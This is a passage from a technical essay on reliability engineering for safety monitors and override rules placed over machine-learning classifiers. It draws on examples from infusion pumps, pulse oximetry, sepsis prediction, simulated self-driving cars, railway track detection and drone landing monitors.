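Improving the classifier can therefore make the whole system worse. For example, a retrained pump model may make fewer errors but more that fall below the limit. According to Popov and Strigini, a change can be known in advance to be safe if it corrects the program on some demands without making it fail on any it previously handled correctly. Developers can rarely show this for a retrained model. Even when they can, the benefit may be tiny, as it was when the pump's classifier made a tenth as many errors on ordinary demands.

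### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

If engineers know only the two overall failure rates, they can be sure only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the lower of the two. For the pump, this limit is 0.299%, the classifier's error rate, so the guarantee is no better than it would be without the rule. To get a lower figure from the formula, engineers need to estimate the covariance. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, think this is about as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

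Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which had two channels that could each shut down the reactor. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to claim that it contained no mistakes. The second channel was much simpler and used fixed wiring, so it might have had no design faults.

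Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and write pfd(A) for A's probability of failure on demand. For B, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They prove that

P(system fails) ≤ pfd(A) × P(B is imperfect)

The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
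2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for its whole life. Knowing which gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

In the covariance formula, the proof replaces *m*(*x*), which varies between situations, with a constant. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the covariance term disappears. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

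In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly, and the same doubt may affect both. For example, a surprising failure of A in testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for causes that could defeat both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + pfd(A) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, which doubles the failure rate in the example to two in 100,000. *C* also limits how much engineers gain from better channels. If pfd(A) and the chance that B is imperfect were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total just above one in 100,000.

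Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative that does not require assessors to judge how their doubts about the two channels are related. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a system failure rate below once in 10 million demands, and adding the two 5% doubts means assessors can be at least 90% confident in that figure.

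However, the remaining 10% matters a great deal because both claims could be badly wrong at once. The same beliefs guarantee only that the system's average failure rate is no higher than about 5%. If the assessors are also certain that pfd(A) is below one in 1,000 and that the chance of B being imperfect is below 10%, this limit falls to about one in 100,000. A low failure figure for a rule is therefore of little use without some evidence about how bad things could be if that figure is wrong.

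### Monitors that act when they should not

An override rule on an aircraft or a pump often watches a controller that runs continuously, and a wrong intervention can cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to such monitors by using rates per hour and treating missed dangers and false interventions separately:

missed dangers per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *F*₁ × *P*₁

false interventions per hour ≤ *M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂

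For missed dangers, *F*₁ is the rate at which the main controller fails dangerously, and *P*₁ is the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. For false interventions, *F*₂ is the rate at which a flawed monitor would intervene wrongly, and *P*₂ is the chance that the monitor has such a flaw. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover failures of anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

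Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a flaw that makes it miss dangers, and the same chance that it has a flaw that makes it intervene wrongly once in 1,000 hours. Ignoring shared parts, a dangerous failure would go uncaught at most once in 10 million hours, but the monitor could intervene wrongly once in a million hours. That rate of false interventions would be acceptable if the monitor only warned a pilot, but perhaps not if it could put the aircraft into a dive. A better controller would not reduce false interventions, because the monitor alone causes them.

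The bound still assumes that the monitor checks for the right condition. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines flight 903 stalled repeatedly and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

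Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its specification required, but implausible data was a poor indicator of faulty electronics. Because such an indicator works better in some situations than in others, they argue that engineers should measure its reliability instead of asking whether it is perfect. But a chance of a miss that varies with the situation can also vary with the classifier's chance of error, which brings back the covariance.

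### A rule with a known blind spot

The bound is least useful for the kind of rule that people most often put over a learned classifier. The pump's hourly limit certainly fails to protect some frail patients, so if its task is to prevent dangerous doses, it is certainly imperfect. Setting P(B is imperfect) to 1 gives

P(system fails) ≤ pfd(A) × 1 = 0.299%

This bound equals the classifier's error rate without any rule, although the rule catches two-thirds of the errors. The bound holds, but it is three times the real rate of joint failure and no better than the limit engineers had before. Littlewood and Povyakalo state that none of their results apply when neither channel could plausibly be perfect and both therefore need a failure rate.

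Adding the blind spot to *C* does not solve the problem, because *C* represents doubt about causes that might affect both channels, and engineers already know that the blind spot exists.

One reply is to ask for slightly less than perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call a channel *quasi-perfect* if it fails on no more than a tiny share of demands, ε. They suggest choosing ε so that a failure is unlikely during the system's whole life. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes 100 demands on it, and an ε of one in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance that the channel never fails. If *q* is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, then

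P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − *q*) + pfd(A) × *q*

If B is quasi-perfect, the system cannot fail more often than B does, which gives the first term. If B is not quasi-perfect, the assumption is again that B fails whenever A does.

This helps when the gap is very small. Suppose a pump's rule has a known blind spot covering one demand in 100,000 and a 1% chance of some larger flaw. With the same classifier, the limit on the system's failure rate falls from 0.299% to about 0.004%. But the original hourly limit misses 0.599% of demands, about 600 times as many as that blind spot. Setting ε at 0.599% would give a limit above the classifier's own error rate.

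Quasi-perfection also depends on where people use the device, whereas a perfect rule would remain perfect in any hospital. If the manufacturer sold the pump to a hospital where patients in the blind spot were 100 times as common, the rule would miss one demand in 1,000, even though nobody had changed it.

Quasi-perfection is attractive mainly because testing can support it. A long run without failures may mean that a channel is perfect or only that it fails extremely rarely, and no amount of testing can distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues show that, under cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes may not increase confidence in perfection, but it does slowly increase confidence in quasi-perfection. In one of their examples, with ε at one in a million, the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect falls from about 10% to 2.5% after 100,000 failure-free demands, and to about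 one in a million after 10 million.

Another reply is to choose a better property for the rule to check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers could not transmit its commands. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. They recommend taking such properties from the safety case for the whole system instead of the software's requirements.

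If no better property is available, engineers can claim less for the rule. "The pump never gives a dangerous dose" is false, but "the pump never gives more than 6 milligrams in an hour" may be true, and engineers can try to prove it. They can then divide the classifier's dangerous errors into those the rule should block, at rate *a*, and those in its blind spot, at rate *b*:

P(system fails) ≤ *a* × P(rule is imperfect at its narrower task) + *b*

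In the pump example, suppose that everything the rule misses is in its blind spot. Of the classifier's 2,990 errors per million demands, 1,001 are then in the blind spot and the rule should block the other 1,989. If there is a 1% chance that the rule is imperfect at its narrower task, the limit is 1% of 1,989, or about 20, plus the 1,001 in the blind spot. That total is about 0.102% of demands, which is close to the true rate of 0.1% and about a third of the previous limit.

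The narrower claim therefore restores the rule's value where the rule works, but nearly all of the remaining risk is now in *b*. A better proof of the rule cannot reduce *b*, because *b* depends on how often patients fall in the blind spot and how often the classifier errs on them. The manufacturer needs enough data on frail patients to measure both. If engineers have overlooked part of the blind spot, they will wrongly count some of its errors in *a* and assume that the rule blocks them.

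## How a learned classifier comes to fail where the rule is blind

When a rule works well within its narrow scope, most of the remaining risk depends on how often the classifier errs in the rule's blind spot. The way developers collect data, train the classifier and update it can make it err more often there than elsewhere, which makes the covariance between the rule's failures and the classifier's positive. This can happen in at least five ways, and the evidence for them ranges from measurements on thousands of patients to a simulation of a single car.

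### Both rely on the same misleading reading

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when the reading falls below 90%, and a trained model combines the same reading with pulse and breathing rate to score the patient's risk of deteriorating. If the oximeter shows 93% when the true figure is 86%, the alarm does not sound and the model's score is too low, even though both are working as designed.

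Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen more often in patients with dark skin. At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. An alarm set to sound when the oximeter reads below 90% would not have sounded in any of these cases.

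*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later found the same pattern outside intensive care, on general wards in US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019. Even when a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading was less reliable for Black patients than for White patients. Checking the sensor once against a blood test therefore does not solve the problem.

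A single alarm limit doesn't suit everyone either. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a study in which a target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%. Raising the limit to 95% for everyone would cause many more false alarms. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that patients with undetected low oxygen fare worse, but found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm.

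The evidence about learned models is more indirect. Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, trained a model only on the fingertip sensor's readings. It predicted low oxygen more accurately than anaesthesiologists who could see all the data recorded in the operating room. But such a model can at best learn to predict what the sensor will show next. If the sensor reads too high for some patients, the model's forecasts for them will be too high as well.

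Better training on the same readings would not remove the disparity. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that the sensor's errors differ on average between Black and White patients and vary more among Black patients. Subtracting a fixed amount from each reading could correct the average but not the spread. The paper concludes that no detector of low oxygen can perform identically for both groups, whether or not it takes race into account. This applies only to detectors that depend on the oximeter, so a deterioration score that weights breathing rate heavily might still catch some of the patients the alarm misses.

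The FDA accepts that the accuracy of pulse oximeters differs somewhat with skin colour. Partly because of this concern, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends how manufacturers should test and label their devices, but it is a non-binding draft and not yet in use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* advises people who monitor themselves at home not to rely on the device alone.

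Some designers deliberately give a safety monitor the same inputs as the model it checks. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), a second trained model uses these inputs to predict how risky the first model's output is. It may recognise situations in which the first model tends to err, but a false reading can mislead both models.

A monitor that relies on the classifier's output has a similar weakness. Bondavalli (2024), in *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems*, tested trained checkers that could reject a classifier's answer. On three tabular datasets, such as network traffic records, a check on the classifier's output rejected at most 4% of inputs of an unknown kind, while a check on the input rejected at least 82%. With images, the input check again rejected more of the unknown inputs, but the output check was better at catching ordinary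 mistakes. It left 5% of answers wrong, compared with 18% for the input check, though it rejected a third of all images. Neither check was a fixed rule, but the results suggest that checking only the output can be nearly useless when the input is of a new kind.

### Missed dangers become examples of safety

Developers usually train a classifier on past records, which partly reflect what existing safeguards detected. Suppose a hospital's pumps gave 1,000 doses that dangerously slowed a patient's breathing. A breathing alarm detected 800 of these, and nurses noticed another 50. In the other 150 cases, the patient recovered without anyone noticing the problem, so the records list those doses as harmless.

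A model that reproduced these records perfectly would miss exactly the 150 dangers that the alarm and the nurses missed. A test on the same records would not reveal the problem, because it would count those 150 mistakes as correct answers.

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how closely a model can follow clinicians' own detection. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk every 20 minutes from their electronic records. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They measured how well it predicted sepsis before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, any of which suggests that the clinicians already suspected it.

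The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
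| Only scores before clinicians appeared to suspect it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was therefore no better than guessing when clinicians most needed help. It used antibiotics as an input, so it could identify patients whom clinicians had already begun to treat.

The decline is also partly due to less information being available earlier in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues compared the Epic model with a simple one that ignored clinicians' orders. When they excluded scores from after clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A rough comparison suggests that more than half of the Epic model's decline did not come from its use of clinicians' orders.

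The study is good evidence that a model can repeat what people already know. It does not show that the model learned from missed cases to treat sepsis as harmless, because the researchers could not identify cases that everyone had missed.

The second version of the model did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and still 0.80–0.90 before clinicians appeared to suspect it. The earlier model's dependence on clinicians was therefore avoidable.

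Each visit counts as one case in these figures, which can make a model that produces many scores look better. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

The problem with labels also remains. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which they acknowledge leaves out anyone who never received treatment. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, developers trained the second version on the same general definition, known as Sepsis-3. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected can therefore count as sepsis-free in both training and testing.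 Neither the improvement between versions nor the high AUROC shows how the model performs on such patients.

Labels can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that accurately predicts when a patient will meet that definition could still raise the alarm after a good clinician would have started antibiotics.

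### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the pump refuses a dose, nobody learns whether the dose would have harmed the patient. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. A refused dose has no recorded outcome, whereas an undetected overdose is recorded with the wrong one.

The problem is worse when people make the decisions, because they often use information missing from the records. Suppose frail patients request 1,000 doses that the hourly limit would allow. Nurses refuse 600 because the patient looks unusually drowsy, and 300 of those would have caused harm. Of the 400 they allow, 20 cause harm.

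The recorded risk is 5%, because only 20 of the 400 delivered doses did harm. The true risk for all 1,000 requests is 32%. If the hospital trains a model on these records and lets it release doses without a nurse, the model will greatly underestimate the danger to frail patients. The hourly limit won't block these doses, because they are all below it.

When a fixed rule blocks an action, engineers at least know which outcomes are missing from the records. If a pump has always refused doses above a limit, a model trained on its records can only extrapolate the effects of higher doses. The rule would catch the resulting errors as long as nobody raised the limit.

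Developers can still make the model worse by labeling blocked doses badly. If they label every blocked dose as dangerous, the model may learn only the hourly limit, and then it won't help catch a smaller dose that is dangerous for a frail patient. If they label blocked doses as harmless because no harm followed, the model may learn that large doses are safe.

Treatment can hide outcomes in the sepsis data too. A patient who receives antibiotics early may never become ill enough to meet the definition, so a correct early warning looks like a false alarm. A warning may also prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition, which makes the warning more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think it had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the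 hospitals had already used alerts from the old one.

Researchers can study missing outcomes more directly in simulators. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained models to dock a simulated spacecraft while an override replaced dangerous commands. One training method, which relies on trying many different actions, made no progress when the model received no signal that the override had acted. The researchers attribute this to the model never encountering the results of unsafe commands. The evidence is weak because the same method almost never docked the spacecraft even without the override.

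They also describe, but did not test, a possible solution: simulating what each blocked command would have done and adding the result to the training data. For a pump, this would require a simulator that accurately predicts how frail patients respond to morphine, and the hospital may lack the data to build one.

### Training with the override switched on

If an override prevents every crash during reinforcement learning, the model may never learn to avoid crashing. It may then depend on the override to operate safely.

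Hamilton and colleagues designed their study partly to find out how often this happens. They trained 880 models on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They varied the learning method, the design of the override and what the model learned from each intervention, and trained ten models for each combination, starting from different random numbers. They tested each finished model 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

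In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The override enforced a speed limit that fell with the distance *d* in metres:

*v* ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205*d*

At 100 metres, the limit is about 0.41 metres per second. The table gives results for one learning method and one override design.

| Task | Penalty for triggering the override in training | Success with override on | Success with override off |
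|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No or yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the two-dimensional task, models trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of tests with the override but only 34% without it. Penalising models for triggering the override reduced this dependence but did not remove it. A different override, which used a safe region computed in advance, nearly eliminated the dependence even without a penalty. Those models succeeded in 85% of tests with the override and 83% without it.

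Dependence on the override was worse in one version of the pendulum task, where the training data recorded the override's corrections as the model's own choices. The models kept the pendulum up for all 200 time steps with the override on, but for only 65 on average with it off.

Whether a model became dependent on the override was partly chance. Models trained the same way from different random numbers could turn out differently, so testing one model is weak evidence about the next version. The most consistently successful approach was to train without an override and penalise violations of the safety limits, which is possible in a simulator but not on a patient.

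Keeping the override on can also help. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers for a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a small four-rotor drone. When the researchers removed the override and its penalty together, a measure of how far the drone strayed from its intended state tripled. The result does not show how much each removal contributed.

A model that depends on the override errs mostly where the override works, so the pair has high coverage. The danger is that both fail together when the override protects less in operation than in training. Hamilton and colleagues' simulated override always knew the spacecraft's exact position and speed. On a real spacecraft, a faulty sensor could report a speed that was too low, and the override would then let a model that had never learned to slow down make a dangerous approach. The researchers did not test this. They either left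 the override working perfectly or switched it off.

A classifier trained on stored records is less exposed to this problem because it takes no actions during training that an override could correct. The finding is more relevant to systems that learn by acting, such as an insulin controller that develops its own dosing strategy.

### Improvement that removes only the errors the rule would catch

Training tends to reduce common errors first, because they contribute most to the average error that developers try to minimise. Engineers also tend to write rules for common, well-understood dangers. As a model improves, it may therefore stop making the mistakes that the rules would have caught but keep making others.

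In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a simulated self-driving car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor braked when it detected an imminent collision. The monitor used conventional software and a LiDAR sensor, while the network used different sensors. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and never changed the monitor.

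The researchers created 2,400 test scenarios by combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four sets of random numbers. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash. This avoided the missing-outcome problem because they already knew what would happen if the monitor did nothing.

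The network drove much more safely alone at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the monitor caught a smaller share of its errors.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per 100 km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes that remained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 50 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 76% |
| Default | 5 | 29 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 57% |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 69 | 51.8 | 17.2 | 75% |
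| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 51 | 30.6 | 20.4 | 60% |

In default traffic, the network alone caused 21 fewer crashes per 100 km at stage 5. But the monitor also prevented about 21 fewer, so the complete car did not crash less often. The remaining crashes rose from 12.0 to 12.5, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published figures.

With twice as many vehicles, the network alone crashed 26% less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. The increase was about 14% with more pedestrians, or with more vehicles and pedestrians together.

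Halving the network's own crash rate makes the complete car safer only if the share of crashes the monitor misses less than doubles. With twice the vehicles, coverage at stage 5 needed to be at least 66% to match the car's safety at stage 2, but it was 60%.

An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 10.7 crashes per 100 km at stage 5, averaged over all four levels of traffic. The car actually had 17.4. Giving the monitor its own sensor did not prevent the problem. An independent sensor helps when bad data would otherwise mislead both parts, but it does not control which mistakes a network stops making.

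Improving the network doesn't always have this effect. Between stages 1 and 2 in default traffic, the network's crash rate fell from 95 to 50 per 100 km and coverage stayed at 76%, so crashes with the monitor also fell by almost half. At every stage, the car was safer with the monitor than with the network alone.

The experiment has limits. Even at its best, the network crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres when it drove alone in default traffic, and a product ready for public roads would make far fewer and perhaps different errors. All five stages came from one course of training, so the results do not show how often training reduces coverage. Under the replay method, the monitor also could not cause accidents by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

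The network also controlled a car rather than classifying inputs. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier, because the rule's coverage still depends on which errors the classifier makes, but the experiment does not show how large the effect would be. Bondavalli's later tests used classifiers, but they compared different kinds of checker and did not follow a single classifier through training.

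Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the model and its monitor together after every change to the model. This is much more work than testing each part separately, especially for a manufacturer that retrains often under a predetermined change control plan. As the car becomes safer, it also has to drive farther in each test to produce enough crashes to measure coverage.

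## Ways to reduce shared blind spots

When joint testing shows that a classifier and its rule fail on the same demands, engineers can take several measures to reduce these shared failures, each addressing different causes. The most ambitious is to make the trained model supply evidence that a simple rule can check.

### Certified Control

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Certified Control, a design by Jackson and colleagues, uses this difference. A car's main software finds LiDAR points that show a clear road, and a short monitor program checks them.

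Suppose the monitor permits gaps of at most 20 centimetres in each direction between neighbouring points. Any object within the car's stopping distance that was both wider and taller than that would have blocked at least one beam, so if the points cover the whole lane, no such object is there. If the main software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its points, a gap remains and the monitor doesn't let the car continue.

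Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when there was only confetti ahead, and rejected it when the researchers made the main software ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that selected the points. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification. They had not yet made the LiDAR sign its points to prevent forgery.

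The monitor in this design doesn't need to know what an object is, so the design removes failures caused by the classifier not recognising one. But the monitor can miss a tall pole that is narrower than the permitted gap between points. The points also show only that the lane is empty now, and a child may run into it a second later. The main drawback is needless stops. A paper bag can block the same beams as a rock, and a bug in the main software can stop the car on an empty road by producing poor evidence.

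Evidence from a camera is weaker. In a second design, the monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from real cars, the monitor caught several wrong detections by a neural network, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid it.

### Two rails as evidence of free track

Rails are easier to check than painted lines because their spacing is fixed. The International Union of Railways (UIC) commissioned the French company CLEARSY to produce a proof of concept based on Certified Control. Henon (2025) presented it in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* at a railway congress in Beijing.

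A neural network predicts the path of the free track from one camera's image. The developers trained it on 650 images from a train simulator game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. A conventional controller then searches for edges along the proposed path in a second camera's image. It checks for two parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with plausible curves and slopes, and calculates how far the verified path extends. If the check fails, the free distance is zero.

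According to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety then depends only on the controller. Henon supports this by claiming that "nothing else than an actual free track" can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train.

The claim is plausible for a car or a fallen tree lying across the rails, but not for a person between them. Suppose the second camera is 2.5 metres above the track, midway between the rails, and an adult stands in the middle of the track. The adult's shoulders are 0.5 metres wide and 1.4 metres above the ground. The strip of ground they hide from the camera is at most

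0.5 × 2.5 / (2.5 − 1.4) ≈ 1.14 metres wide

If a person stands between the rails, both rails can remain visible, so the controller would approve the track. A camera half a metre to one side would lose sight of part of a rail behind this person, but it would still see both rails if someone were lying lengthwise between them. A train about 3 metres wide also extends nearly 0.8 metres beyond each rail, so it could hit a person standing beside the track even when both rails are fully visible.

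The safety argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does, even if the network proposes a path through a person. But the controller verifies only that the rails are visible and have the right shape. This check may not identify the right track, because a neighbouring one has the same spacing.

The check removes some shared failures. A displaced camera or an imaginary curve would probably make the two views disagree, and thick fog would hide the rails and reduce the free distance. But snow or weeds on the rails would also stop the train. Henon describes the system as a proof of concept, not a product, and says it measures distance poorly because the cameras have no zoom. The presentation reports no trials with people or objects on the track.

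A better controller might also require LiDAR points covering the whole space the train will pass through. This would work best at low speed. Beams 0.1 degrees apart are about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, but at a kilometre they are 1.75 metres apart and a person could fit between them. A train at 160 km/h needs more than a kilometre to stop.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

When no simple rule can check the classifier's answer, a monitor can still check whether the classifier is within its *operational design domain*, the conditions it was designed for. The input manager in ASTM F3269-21 is a suitable place for this check.

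Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested the idea at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They used a drone in place of an air taxi, with a neural network to detect people on the landing site. The network's domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a fixed area. On some of the 12 flights, they deliberately went outside these limits.

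The 587 randomly chosen, labelled images contained 684 mannequins standing in for people. The network found 51% of the mannequins overall, but 87% in the images taken within the limits. The share of its detections that were correct rose from 74% to 96%.

A fixed rule on height, speed and angle would therefore have removed many of the network's errors. The rule uses separate sensors, so it doesn't need to analyse the image. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, and the rule would not have been triggered in those cases. The rule also prevents the drone from using the network outside those limits.

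The researchers also covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to blur the images. Brightness, colour saturation and contrast barely changed, but a measure of the number of edges fell to at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on flights within the limits. A simple threshold on this measure would perfectly separate the blurred images from those taken on flights within the limits. The test covered only one flight and one kind of blur, and the monitor was not connected to the autopilot.

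In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested several monitors on a network that finds runways in images. They added fog, blur and noise to the images without changing the aircraft's recorded position or angle. A monitor that checks only position and angle cannot detect these changes, so they added a second monitor for image properties and a third for the network's internal signals.

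### What a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for comparing monitors. *Safety gain* is the harm a monitor prevents, *residual hazard* is the harm that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work it stops. In the simplest case, every wrong answer counts as equally harmful. Suppose a network checks 1,000 images of a landing site:

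| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 855 | 10 |
| Monitor rejects | 95 | 40 |

The monitor catches 40 of the 50 errors, so its coverage is 80%. The safety gain is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, the residual hazard is 1%, and the availability cost is 9.5%.

Suppose developers then retrain the network and it makes only 20 errors, of which the monitor catches 10. The safety gain falls to 1% and coverage to 50%, but the residual hazard is still 1%, so the landing site is as safe as before. Residual hazard is therefore the figure to track when a model changes. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's results with one model may not hold for another.

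### Unfamiliar inputs and learned monitors

Another kind of monitor rejects inputs that differ from the training data. This helps if the rule's writers and the classifier's developers overlooked the same unusual situation. However, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that some unfamiliar inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous.

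In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of neural network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse with blurred or deliberately manipulated images. The missed errors were on familiar images, so better detection of unfamiliar images would not catch them.

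In practice, a detector is usually a trained model and can learn to accept the classifier's mistakes. Developers often build it from the classifier's training data and treat all of that data as safe, even the examples the classifier gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed those examples, one type of detector caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and about the same share of its rejections were false alarms.

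Developers can instead train a monitor to predict when the classifier will do badly. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, researchers add haze and blur to images of road signs and measure how accurately the classifier reads them. The monitor learns to recognise images on which accuracy would fall below 70%, when the car should slow down, or below 40%, when it should stop driving itself. But if the developers simulate haze and blur but not low sun, the monitor may accept low-sun images that the classifier can't read, and the two would share a blind spot. The monitor is also a second opaque model, which is harder to inspect than a fixed rule.

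A fixed rule can also check whether the classifier's outputs make sense over time. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) raised a warning if a nearby pedestrian vanished from a network's output without leaving the area it was watching. In 100 difficult runs, the network failed without warning 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures. It gave no false alarms in normal runs. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than the monitor, but such a gap is itself a blind spot. With only 31 failures, the true share of misses could be as high as about 21%. A rule about vanishing pedestrians also can't help someone the network never detected.

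### Classifiers that abstain

A classifier can also withhold uncertain answers. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*. The table shows how one type of classifier performed at detecting attacks on a computer network and leaks in machinery. The tests included kinds of attack and leak that were not in the training data.

| Task | Reason to withhold | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
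|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Confidence below 80% | 12.33% | 12.31% | 0.12% | 24% |
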